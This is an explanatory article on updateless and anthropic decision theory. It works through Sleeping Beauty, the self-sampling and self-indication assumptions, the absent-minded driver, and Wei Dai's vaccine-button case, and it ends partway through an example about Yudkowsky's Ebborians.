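# How agents that do not update on their location should weight their decisions across places, copies and worlds

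## What does it mean not to update on where you are?

An agent that follows an updateless decision theory works out which rule of behaviour does best by its starting assumptions, before it takes any particular observation into account. It then follows that rule whatever it observes. Under most other theories of rational choice, the agent first revises its beliefs in light of its evidence, then picks the act that looks best by the revised beliefs. The two procedures often lead to the same act, but they can lead to different ones when the agent does not know where, when or who it is, for example because someone has copied it or erased part of its memory. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) and Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) both grew out of such cases. In this literature, "anthropic" reasoning is reasoning about what follows from the fact that one exists as an observer.

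### Which world, and where in it

A *world* here is a complete way things could be, described without saying where in it the agent is. A *location* is where, when or who the agent might be within a world. An agent can be unsure about either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with an example from the philosopher John Perry. Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had been right that a shopper was making a mess, but had not known which shopper he was. In a common metaphor, he had an accurate map of the world but did not know where to put the "you are here" arrow.

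Some philosophers doubt that this is a special kind of ignorance. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever compare Perry to a man who hunts for Clark Kent while walking past Superman, not knowing they are the same person. Neither mistake, they argue, has anything to do with the self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that, even so, Perry's new belief differs from any belief that picks him out by a name or description, since he could have held all of those and still kept pushing his cart.

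Suppose a machine makes two exact duplicates of a person, puts them in identical rooms and tells both of them everything about the arrangement. Each duplicate knows which world is actual but not which room it is in, and no further description of the world from outside would tell it.

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The Sleeping Beauty problem involves uncertainty about both the world and one's location in it. Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) brought it to the attention of philosophers. Robert Stalnaker had given the problem its name after learning of similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published a version in 1997 without settling on an answer.

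In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she cannot tell what day it is. What credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) should she then have that the coin landed heads? The problem has two worlds and three locations: Monday in the heads world, Monday in the tails world, and Tuesday in the tails world.

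The incubator, which Nick Bostrom set out in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002), is a variant of Sleeping Beauty with created people in place of wakings. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails, in separate dark rooms. (This swaps Bostrom's heads and tails to match Sleeping Beauty.) The structure is the same except that there is no equivalent of Sunday, because nobody exists before the toss to have a view about the coin or make a plan for the people the machine will create.

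### Two rules for belief

Philosophers have mostly answered such questions with one of two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer keeps the ordinary probabilities for the worlds, then reasons as if she were drawn at random from the members of her *reference class* in her own world. Her reference class is the set of observers she counts herself among. Bostrom's simplest example is a dungeon of a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in cells painted red. A prisoner who knows only this should presumably be 90% confident that his cell is blue.

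Under SSA, Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2. If the coin landed heads, it is certainly Monday. If it landed tails, she splits the remaining 1/2 evenly between the two days, 1/4 each, so her credence that it is Monday is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The appeal of this answer is that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no new information about the coin and no reason to change her credence in heads.

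Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), Beauty instead reasons as if she were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more observers. Each of the three possible wakings has a 1/2 probability of occurring, so she gives each the same credence, 1/3. Her credence is therefore 1/3 in heads and 2/3 in its being Monday. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads, and Beauty cannot tell her present waking from the rest.

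Elga also gave an argument for 1/3 that does not depend on repeating the experiment. If Beauty learns on waking that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because the two days would feel exactly alike to her and the same world is actual either way. If she learns instead that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers need the coin only to decide about Tuesday, so they could toss it on Monday night, and she should give a fair coin that has not yet been tossed a 1/2 chance of landing heads. So before she learns either, her credence in tails-Monday should equal her credence in tails-Tuesday and also her credence in heads-Monday. The three credences sum to one, so each is 1/3.

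| Beauty's credence on waking | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday, whatever the coin | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, once she learns it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Both rules have a counterintuitive result, and the last row shows the one for SSA. A Beauty who starts at 1/2 and updates in the normal way on learning that it is Monday becomes 2/3 confident of heads on a coin that may not have been tossed yet. Under SIA, her credence in heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has lost no memories by then and has learned nothing that rules out any world, and on Sunday she could see the drop coming. Elga accepted this as a surprising fact about rational belief. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that 1/2 seems right both on waking and on learning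 that it is Monday, but the ordinary rule for updating makes it impossible to say both.

SSA has a further problem in the reference class. In Bostrom's incubator the first person has a black beard and the second, if there is one, a white beard. When the lights come on, a man who sees that his beard is black moves, under SSA, from 1/2 to 2/3 in the view that he is alone. But in a later chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom applied the rule to observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience, and asked what happens if moments spent in the dark and moments spent looking at a black beard belong to different classes. The man's credence then stays at 1/2. Nothing in the coin or the rooms has changed, only the choice of whom to count. SIA avoids this, since any class gives the same answer so long as it includes everyone the observer might be. (Bostrom reserves the name SIA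 for the preference for populous worlds and speaks of SSA and SIA combined. Armstrong folds the two into one rule, which he describes as the commoner usage.)

The dispute continues. The reading list for Elga's Princeton graduate seminar *Decision Theory* (2025) includes a 2024 article arguing that the alternatives to SIA are doomed, and work questioning whether self-locating belief exists at all.

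Armstrong proposed leaving the question unresolved because he saw no neutral way to choose between two methods of scoring Beauty. A credence of 1/3 does best if she is scored by how many of her wakings she judges correctly, and 1/2 does best if she is scored by how many runs of the experiment she judges correctly. Even a settled credence would not tell her what to do, because her decision also depends on how much she cares about her other wakings and on whether she may reason that she will make the same choice in them. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, forbids that reasoning, while evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect given that one does it, allows it. An evidential reasoner who accepts SSA generally acts just as a causal reasoner who accepts SIA does, so an onlooker could not infer Beauty's credence from her behaviour, including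 her bets.

### Prior, measure, policy, utility

An updateless agent needs four things in order to choose, and a credence about its present location is not among them.

The *prior* is the set of weights the agent puts on worlds before it considers its observations. Beauty's prior is 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Armstrong calls these the non-anthropic probabilities, the ones that someone living in none of the worlds would give. Believers in SSA and SIA agree on them, which is much of their appeal as a starting point.

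A *measure* is a more general notion that assigns a non-negative weight to each world or location, with a finite total. A probability distribution is a measure whose total is one, but a measure can have another total and need not express anyone's belief. If each of Beauty's three wakings gets the full weight of its world, the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, which total 3/2. Rescaling them to sum to one gives the SIA credences. Dividing the tails world's weight between its two wakings instead gives the SSA credences. Someone who refuses to call these numbers probabilities can therefore still use the arithmetic of either rule.

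A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe. An agent that might see either of two signals and can take either of two acts has four possible policies. Beauty's case is simpler because her wakings all look alike to her. Her policy specifies a single act for every waking that occurs, so she cannot choose one act for Monday and another for Tuesday.

*Utility* is a number that says how good an outcome is according to the agent, and the agent tries to maximize its weighted average, the expected utility. For an updateless agent, an outcome is a whole history, including what happens at locations other than its own. We therefore need to specify whose good counts, such as whether Beauty on Monday would give up a chocolate so that Beauty on Tuesday could have three. Armstrong points out that identical agents can still want different things if their wishes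 contain the word "my", like two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries.

### Updating first, or choosing a policy first

Agents usually update by conditionalization, which means setting the weight of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero and scaling up the rest so that they again sum to one. This works well for hypotheses that stay true or stay false, such as claims about the atomic number of lead, but badly for hypotheses about location, including location in time. A professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon has to lose that certainty as time passes, but conditionalization never lowers a certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that the rule needs to be amended or supplemented, and there are several rival proposals for how to do so.

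An updateless agent has no need of the amendment. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure in symbols. For every policy f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to that history if it adopts f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total. All of this happens before any input arrives. When the agent then observes X, it looks up f*(X) and does that.

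The order of work can matter, as in this example adapted from the entry on UDT at LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this theory first appeared. Alice warns Bob that she will retaliate if he steals from her. Suppose she would lose 10 from a theft and a further 20 from retaliating. Bob can tell what sort of person she is, and would certainly steal from a forgiving Alice but has only a one in ten chance of stealing from one who carries out her threats. Alice therefore loses 10 if her policy is to forgive, and an expected 3 (one tenth of 30) if it is to retaliate. Once Bob has stolen, an Alice who updates on the theft sees only that retaliating would lose her another 20, so she does not retaliate. The updateless Alice does, because retaliating was the best policy by her prior.

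Such an agent still uses evidence. Its policy can prescribe a different act for each observation, and the best policy often does. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced the theory, gives the example of an agent that has to state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white, and the agent earns more for more accurate forecasts. The best policy is to answer with the proportion of red among the remaining balls: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated at every draw would give the same numbers. Dai's agent reaches them without setting the probability of any world to zero, because it can leave out of its calculation any world that its present choice does not affect.

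In the same post, Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives an input and must return an output. The world is like a large program that runs the algorithm as a subroutine, possibly in several places. The algorithm returns the same output everywhere it runs on a given input, so it should consider all those places together and choose the output whose overall results it most prefers. The LessWrong user cousin_it put it more bluntly in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010): "You're all your copies at once." Until Beauty finds out which day it is, she can act as if there were no fact of the matter.

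Dai's first version of the theory had a flaw, which the LessWrong entry illustrates with a coin flip. The agent sees how the coin landed and can ask for $10 or $20, but it gets the money only if a simulation of it, shown the other face, asks for the same amount. If the agent picks an answer for each face separately and happens to expect its counterpart to ask for $10, it does best to ask for $10 too, and the counterpart can settle on $10 for the same reason. An agent that compares whole policies would choose $20 on both faces, since that pays $20, while $10 on both pays $10 and a mixture pays nothing. In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses the entire policy at once.

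### Where the idea came from

Dai came to UDT from the problem of self-location. He had earlier devised UDASSA, a rule that weights each observer-moment by how simply it can be specified, and in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* he recalls moving away from it before arriving at UDT. He published the new theory on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, in a post that did not yet use the name. He says he wrote it partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had talked of a "timeless decision theory" but showed no sign of publishing it.

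Armstrong developed ADT from 2011 and set it out in full in his 2017 paper. Announcing that paper in *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, he called ADT "basically a piece of UDT applied to anthropic problems". He presents ADT as a theory that brings certain gains to agents who follow it, not as the ideal theory of choice.

Three questions remain about such an agent. The first is how it chooses when its policy takes effect in several places with different results. The second is how its choices look to an observer, who may find it hard to believe that the agent has no opinion about where it is. The third is where its weights come from, since most agents have nothing like the fair coin that gave Beauty her weights.

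## How does such an agent choose what to do?

In simpler notation than McAllister's, the score that an updateless agent gives to a policy f is

V(f) = Σ measure(w) × utility(w, f),

where the sum runs over the worlds w that the agent takes into account, and utility(w, f) is how good the whole history of w would be if the agent followed f everywhere in it. If the agent is unsure how a world would turn out under f, it uses the average over the possibilities. It adopts the policy with the highest score.

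### Working through the rule

Dai's *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a forum post about one of the problems that led him to UDT, describes a case simple enough to work through in full. Researchers copy a woman in her sleep, and she and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A injects whoever presses it with vaccine A, and button B with vaccine B. Button C injects the original with A and the copy with B. She wants only for at least one of them to get a working vaccine. Dai gave no numbers, so suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and her prior is 1/2 for each.

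She first lists the two worlds, one where only vaccine A works and one where only vaccine B works. Next she finds every location where her policy takes effect. Each world has two, the original's room and the copy's, and the same policy applies in both because the rooms look the same. Then she works out the combined result of the two presses. If her policy is to press A, both women get vaccine A, and she gets what she wants in only one world. If her policy is to press C, one woman gets vaccine A and the other gets vaccine B, so she gets what she wants in both worlds. Finally, she multiplies the utility in each world by that world's measure and adds the results.

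| Policy | Utility if only A works | Utility if only B works | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Press B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Press C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a coin does better than just choosing A or just choosing B because each woman tosses her own coin, and both get the useless vaccine only a quarter of the time.

The halves in this calculation are weights on worlds, and the calculation doesn't use the woman's probability of being the original. Even if she were 90% confident that she was the original, every number in the table would stay the same, because the history she is judging includes both rooms, whichever one she is in.

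### When the choice is the same as after updating

Most decisions are not like this, and in most of them the agent ends up doing what an ordinary Bayesian would do. Take a gardener who looks at the evening sky and decides whether to cover her seedlings. Covering them is a chore that costs her 2, and a frost costs her 10 if she has left them uncovered. Her prior puts 0.30 on a clear evening followed by frost, 0.20 on a clear evening without frost, 0.05 on a cloudy evening followed by frost and 0.45 on a cloudy evening without it. She has four policies:

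| Policy | Expected loss from clear evenings | Expected loss from cloudy evenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cover only if clear | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cover only if cloudy | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Never cover | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The best policy is to cover the seedlings only if the sky is clear. A gardener who updates on the sky reaches the same policy. On a clear evening her credence in frost becomes 0.30/0.50, or 60%, so she expects to lose 6 by leaving the seedlings uncovered and 2 by covering them. On a cloudy evening her credence is 10%, so she expects to lose 1 by leaving them uncovered and 2 by covering them. These losses are double those in the table because she has divided by 0.5, the weight of the worlds with that sky. Her choice is the same because dividing both losses by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger.

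The same holds whenever an act that follows an observation x makes a difference only in worlds that contain x. The score then splits into a separate sum for each observation:

V(f) = Σₓ [ Σ measure(w) × utility(w, f(x)) ], with the inner sum over the worlds that contain x.

Since each inner sum depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the agent can find the best act for each observation separately. If a single world contains several different observations, this also requires that their contributions to utility add. Dividing an inner sum by the total measure of its worlds gives the expected utility that a Bayesian would calculate after seeing x. This is why Dai's agent with the urn of red and white balls made the same forecasts as someone who updated at every draw.

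One standard defence of Bayesian updating has much the same form. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) sketches Brown's 1976 argument that, if you will face a decision after learning something, your prior credences lead you to expect to decide best by conditionalizing on what you learn. On this defence, conditionalizing is good because it carries out the plan that looks best beforehand, so the defence does not support updating when that would lead the agent away from the plan.

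Such cases arise when an act has consequences in worlds that the agent's evidence has ruled out. Alice's retaliation against Bob was one, because her disposition to retaliate also affected the worlds where Bob never stole. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls the resulting conflict dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent asked to commit to a decision early on strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. People who set an alarm at night and switch it off in the morning are also inconsistent in this way, but their desire to stay in bed changes, whereas only Alice's evidence does.

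### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can produce the same conflict without threats or a second person. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver problem in the same 1997 paper as their version of Sleeping Beauty, and Dai discussed it in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, using a later analysis by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry. A driver has two junctions ahead that look the same, and at each one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

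He would like to drive on at the first junction and turn off at the second, but he cannot follow that plan because he cannot tell them apart. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the matter to chance. Let p be his probability of driving on at each junction. He gets 4 if he drives on once and then turns off, which has probability p(1 − p), and 1 if he drives on twice, which has probability p². The value of the policy is therefore

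4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. In Dai's UDT solution, the agent's only input at each junction is a random string of digits, and the best policy is to turn off for one third of the possible strings. Randomness helps because the agent could not otherwise act differently at the two junctions.

If the driver could set his probabilities of driving on separately, p₁ at the first junction and p₂ at the second, his expected payoff would be p₁(4 − 3p₂). With both at 2/3, raising p₁ slightly adds 2 per unit of probability, and raising p₂ slightly subtracts 2. The driver has to raise both or neither, so the gain and loss cancel, which is why the balance falls at 2/3. At p = 1/2 the figures are +2.5 and −1.5, so he should drive on more often.

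Each of these pulls is the chance of reaching the junction multiplied by the difference that driving on makes there. At 2/3 that is 1 × 2 for the first junction and 2/3 × (−3) for the second. (When all such products have the same sign, rescaling them to sum to one gives each location's effective weight.)

Now suppose the driver has planned all this at home, comes to a junction, and wonders which one it is. On average, three trips under his plan take him to the first junction three times and the second twice, so he might put his chance of being at the first at 0.6. If he is at the first, driving on with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. He weights these by 0.6 and 0.4 and finds that the total is greatest at p = 1/3. He now wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned only what he expected to learn when he set out.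 If he drives on with probability 1/3 at every junction, he will average 1 per trip, the same as if he never turned off.

The driver is wrong to keep 0.6 as his chance of being at the first junction while he considers other policies, because that figure came from a policy of driving on two times in three. In the discussion under Dai's post, readers made this chance depend on p. One used 1/(1 + p), which corresponds to SIA, and found a best p of about 0.53. Another used 1 − p/2, which corresponds to SSA, and got about 0.58. Both values differ from the plan's two in three and give a lower expected payoff.

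| How the driver sets his odds of being at the first junction | Chance of driving on | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Does not use any | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| SSA odds, recalculated for each policy | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| SIA odds, recalculated for each policy | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Keeps them fixed at 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The reader who derived 0.53 also explained that the sum is wrong because it counts a trip twice if the driver reaches both junctions, although he is paid only once. With SIA odds, the driver maximizes 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which is twice the payoff per trip divided by the average number of junctions he reaches. Dividing by the number of junctions favours policies that end the trip early. The same reader thought SIA odds were still right for a driver who bets on his payoff separately at each junction.

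A defender of 0.53 can say that the driver learns from seeing a junction that he has not already turned off at the first. At a junction, he does expect more from 0.53, about 1.67 against 1.60 for the original plan. But he wants the money from the trip, and over many trips a driver who uses 0.53 earns less than one who follows the original plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry keep the driver's odds about which junction he is at and still arrive at 2/3. Their driver treats his choice at the other junction as fixed and considers changing only his choice at this one. Suppose he drives on two times in three. Driving on here then gains him 2 if he is at the first junction, which has probability 0.6, and loses him 3 if he is at the second, which has probability 0.4. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 1.2, so he has no reason to change. Aumann, Hart and Perry call such a choice action-optimal.

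Dai does not dispute the arithmetic, but he points out that the test is more complicated and less reliable than choosing the best plan. Some problems have several action-optimal choices, only one of which is the best plan. If the driver has no way to randomize, this problem has no action-optimal choice. A driver who always went straight on would think himself equally likely to be at either junction, and would expect 2 from turning off instead of 1. A driver who always turned off would know he was at the first junction, and would expect 4 from driving on just this once. Yet always driving on is still the best plan. The driver could simply remember that plan, or work it out again at each junction. Dai's guesses about why this solution was passed over include that it looked too obvious to publish, and that it leaves out the probability of being at the first junction, which intuitively ought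 to matter. Arbital's *Absentminded driver* also gives 2/3 as the correct answer, and adds that causal decision theories have difficulty reaching it and some versions never do.

One participant in the discussion granted that UDT works but called it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. Another replied that, because the driver is at both junctions on some trips, "I am at the first junction and not the second" is not a proper event, and so there is nothing for him to believe. The decision problem does not require a claim that strong, because the driver can choose 2/3 without using the odds that he is at the first junction, whether or not those odds exist.

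### Why a location is not just another unknown

Dai's post on the vaccine buttons gives a more general argument for leaving such odds out. It concerns the axiom of independence, one of the assumptions from which theorists derive the rule of maximizing expected utility. According to the axiom, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer a chance p of A, with C otherwise, to a chance p of B, with C otherwise. For example, someone who would rather win a bicycle than a radio should also prefer a lottery ticket for the bicycle to one for the radio, if both tickets have the same odds and the same consolation prize.

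The axiom is plausible when p is the probability that a world is actual. Only one world is actual, so what would have happened in the others need not affect how much the agent likes what happens in this one. This reasoning does not apply to two locations in the same world, because things happen at both. What happens at one can physically affect what happens at the other, or the agent can care about the combination.

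The woman with the vaccines cares about the combination, so the value to her of getting vaccine A depends on what the other woman gets. Suppose she treats "which of the two am I?" as an ordinary unknown with even odds, and describes outcomes from her own point of view, as "I get vaccine A" or "I get vaccine B". She has no preference between these, so by independence she should have no preference between getting B for certain and a half chance of each. But button B gives her B for certain, button C gives her a half chance of each, and she rightly prefers C.

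She could instead describe the outcomes from outside, as "both get A" or "one gets each". This doesn't violate the axiom, but the outcome is then the same whichever woman she is, so the probability of being the original no longer affects her choice. Dai concluded that "probability of being at a location" would need a new meaning, based on its use in some extended decision theory, and that until it had one, it was not completely clear what people were arguing about in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

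This is an argument against treating locations as unknowns and then judging each one separately. It is compatible with maximizing expected utility, because the updateless score V(f) is itself an expected utility, with whole worlds as the unknowns. The argument applies only where the locations interact. If the woman had only wanted as many effective injections as possible, she could have valued each room separately and added up the values without going wrong.

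Ordinary game theory is a good way to solve this problem. If we treat the two women as players who want the same thing and write down the outcome of each pair of presses, we find that both should press C, and the paradox disappears. This solution supports Dai's conclusion, because it doesn't use a probability of being one player rather than the other either.

It is also not enough to apply game theory's usual test, that no player could do better by changing only her own move. A group can pass this test and still do badly, like the agent and its simulation that both settled for $10 instead of $20. A commenter on Dai's post proposed comparing whole strategies instead, treating each act as part of a single overall decision. An agent that does not know its location can then choose only strategies that prescribe the same act in situations it cannot tell apart. The commenter also suggested that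 independence is only an approximation even for separate worlds, because agents in different possible worlds could in effect trade with each other. Another participant flatly rejected the idea of such trade. The vaccine argument does not depend on it, since both women are in the same world.

### Why UDT came to choose whole policies

Dai's original UDT did not compare whole strategies. As McAllister sets it out, that version, now called UDT1, waits for an input X and then scores each possible output Y by

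EU(Y, given X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

Here M(X, Y, E) is the probability that history E would occur if the algorithm returned Y on input X. But E usually also depends on what the algorithm returns on other inputs. The formula does not specify those outputs, so the agent has to guess them, even though they are its own choices.

This can fail when two copies of an agent, in rooms numbered 1 and 2, each press a red or a green button and win $20 if the colours differ. If each copy expects the other to press the opposite colour to its own, both colours look equally good to it. Being copies, they would break the tie in the same way, so both would press, say, red and win nothing. They would win if the copy in room 1 expected the other to press green and so pressed red, while the copy in room 2 expected the other to press red and so pressed green. But UDT1 has no step that ensures they make these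 guesses.

In the revised version, UDT1.1, the agent sets its room number aside and lists the four policies: red in both rooms, green in both, red in 1 and green in 2, or green in 1 and red in 2. The last two tie for best. Neither copy has used its room number yet, so both do the same calculation and still break the tie in the same way. This now helps them, because they pick the same policy and each then looks up the color for its own room.

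The revision did not catch on everywhere. According to LessWrong, functional decision theory, a later and very similar proposal, does not include it.

It also makes the search much larger. An agent with two possible acts and thirty possible observations has 2³⁰ policies, more than a billion, whereas UDT1 would compare two acts for the one observation it received. No real agent could score all its policies before it started to act. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* concludes that an agent with unlimited computing power could commit itself at birth to everything worth committing to, and would never need to reason updatelessly afterwards. A limited agent cannot think of every useful commitment in advance, but it can act as if it had made one once it realises that the commitment would have been worth making.

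### How many places does one decision cover?

So far it has been clear where a policy takes effect. The woman decides for two rooms and the driver for two junctions. In other cases it is much less clear, and the answer depends on M, the function that relates policies to histories. McAllister, following Dai, calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition", and the theory does not specify how it works. LessWrong describes what is missing as a theory of logical uncertainty, which would set out how confident an agent should be about things it could in principle calculate but has not, such as what a given program will output. The agent needs this even for its own behaviour, since it does not yet know what it will decide.

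Exact copies with the same input are the easy case, because they all make the same decision. Copies that receive different inputs can act differently, but a single policy still specifies what each one does, as with the numbered rooms.

Near copies are harder to account for. If researchers had altered a few of the second woman's memories, she would probably still press the same button, but not certainly. The agent can then give a policy partial credit for the near copy's act. If adopting the policy raises the probability that the near copy does the same from 0.3 to 0.8, the agent should credit the policy with half of what that act is worth. The same arithmetic applies to agents who are not copies but face a similar choice and make it in a similar way, though nobody has a reliable method for finding the probabilities in their case.

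Theorists also disagree about what kind of dependence should count. LessWrong describes UDT as judging consequences in the way evidential decision theory does. It also quotes Nate Soares, who says that Dai does not accept functional decision theory's approach, which uses a diagram of what depends on what. Soares says Dai hopes for an approach based on conditioning under logical uncertainty. An updateless agent judges by its prior, however, so it can reach different answers from an evidential reasoner who updates. An evidential reasoner who has already read the turnout figures for an election can no longer treat her own decision to vote as evidence about how many others voted, but an updateless agent still can, because it does not use the figures when it scores its policies.

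People who have recently met these theories tend to overestimate how many others their decisions cover, as in the usual example of voting. Suppose a woman expects her one vote to make no difference, but votes because she thinks she is in effect deciding for thousands of similar people. Her decision then depends on an argument about correlated decisions, so it is evidence mainly about other people whose decisions depend on the same argument. If her candidate has 10,000 supporters in the district and ten of them think about voting in this way, she is deciding for about ten votes. The rest will vote or stay at home for reasons of their own. She may still have a good reason to vote, because even one vote has a small chance of deciding a high-stakes election, but a causal decision theorist could give her the same reason.

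Someone who treats her rivals well because of an argument from updateless decision theory should likewise not expect rivals who have never heard of it to become kinder in return. They share her language and culture, and perhaps her temperament, but not the reasoning behind her decision.

Even a perfect correlation between two agents' choices may not give either more reason to act, because they may want opposite things. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of some law deliberate in exactly the same way about whether to give $1,000 to their own campaigns, so that either both give or neither does. If a dollar has the same effect on both sides, the gifts cancel, and a supporter who counts both places should keep her money. If the opponent's dollars have more effect, the supporter's policy of giving makes the law less likely to pass, and she should prefer not to give even if giving cost her nothing.

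The opponent's calculation gives the opposite result, that he should prefer both to give. Once each of them has worked this out, they no longer act alike. In McAllister's definition, the utility function is part of the algorithm's specification, so two agents with opposite utilities run different algorithms, however similar their habits of thought. Their choices could stay perfectly correlated only if both followed a shared habit without checking it against what they wanted.

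## Why does it act as if it were where its choices matter most?

An updateless agent whose policy covers several locations often has to accept a loss at one to gain at another. It compares the two by considering the measure of each location and how much good its choice can do there. Sometimes it can do so much good in an unlikely location that it arranges most of its behaviour around that location. An observer would probably conclude that the agent was confident of being there.

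### From scores to weights

Suppose the agent's policy takes effect at several locations and the effects add up. The utility of each world is then a background amount, which the agent cannot change, plus a contribution from each location in that world. Suppose also that each contribution is proportional to what the policy yields there, counted in some unit such as pounds or doses of medicine. A location's *stakes* are the value that one unit adds there. The agent's score for a policy f becomes

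V(f) = constant + Σ measure(ℓ) × stakes(ℓ) × result(ℓ, f),

where the sum runs over the locations ℓ, measure(ℓ) is the measure of the world that contains ℓ, and result(ℓ, f) is the number of units that f yields at ℓ.

The constant is the same for every policy, so the agent can drop it. As in the gardener's case, it can also divide the rest by a positive number without changing its choice, and here it divides by the total of measure times stakes over all the locations. It is then maximizing

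Σ weight(ℓ) × result(ℓ, f), where weight(ℓ) = measure(ℓ) × stakes(ℓ) / total.

These are the *effective weights*. If no location has negative stakes, each weight lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to 1, so they have the form of a probability distribution. The agent chooses exactly as it would if the weights were its credences about where it was and it valued a unit equally everywhere.

The weights even respond to evidence as probabilities do. Suppose blue carpets are twice as common at location B as at location A. When the agent decides what to do on seeing a blue carpet, its decision takes effect only where the carpet is blue, so the weight of B relative to A doubles, just as a Bayesian's odds on B would.

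### A ticket on "I am at B"

Consider a woman who cannot tell which of two situations she is in. In situation A, which has measure 0.9, her life is comfortable and an extra £1 is worth 1 to her. In situation B, which has measure 0.1, she is ill and short of money for medicine, and an extra £1 is worth 50. Someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if she is at B. If her policy is to buy it at a price of q pounds, she loses q at A and gains 1 − q at B, so the purchase adds

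0.9 × 1 × (−q) + 0.1 × 50 × (1 − q) = 5 − 5.9q

to her score. She should buy at any price below 5/5.9, or about £0.85, and this is also the effective weight of B. An onlooker who took her bets at face value would say she was 85% sure of being at B.

Her measure for B is 0.1 throughout. She likes the ticket because it moves money from A to B. At a price of 80p, she loses 80p in A, where she would hardly miss it, and gains 20p in B, where she badly needs it. Weighted by measure and stakes, the loss is 0.72 and the gain is 1.

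Now suppose that she buys the ticket with hours of free time, that a winning ticket gives her one hour, and that an hour is worth 1 to her at A and 2 at B. She should give up at most 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18 of an hour. The table shows how her limit changes with the kind of thing she bets.

| What she stakes and wins | Value of a unit at A | Value of a unit at B | Most she would pay for a ticket worth one unit at B |
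|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds | 1 | 50 | 0.85 |
| Hours | 1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Something she values equally at both | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Something of no use to her at B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Something of no use to her anywhere | 0 | 0 | No answer |

Her limit equals the measure of B only when a unit is worth the same to her in both situations.

The same arithmetic applies to agents that do update. A homeowner might pay £300 for insurance that pays out £200,000 after a fire, although she puts the chance of a fire at one in a thousand and so expects to get back only £200 on average. She would break even if the chance were one and a half in a thousand, but she can buy the insurance without believing that, because money would be worth more to her if her house had burned down. Financial economists call the probabilities implied by such prices *risk-neutral probabilities*, and these are also products of a belief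 and a value. For an updateless agent, the measure takes the place of the belief.

### Dai's example of the flat beings

Dai gave a stranger illustration while discussing a parable by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's *Where Experience Confuses Physicists* (2008) concerns the Ebborians, flat beings with brains like sheets of paper. An Ebborian reproduces by splitting down its thickness into two thinner sheets. The Ebborians discover that their whole planet is also splitting, along a fourth dimension, and that each split duplicates everyone on it. Their apparent chance of ending up in one of the resulting worlds is proportional to the square of that world's thickness, and they cannot explain why it should be the square. (Physicists face a similar question in quantum mechanics, where the chance of an outcome goes as the square of a quantity called its amplitude.)

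If the Ebborians added a law that things are real in proportion to the square of their thickness, it would look arbitrary, because they could replace the square with a cube without changing the physics inside any world.

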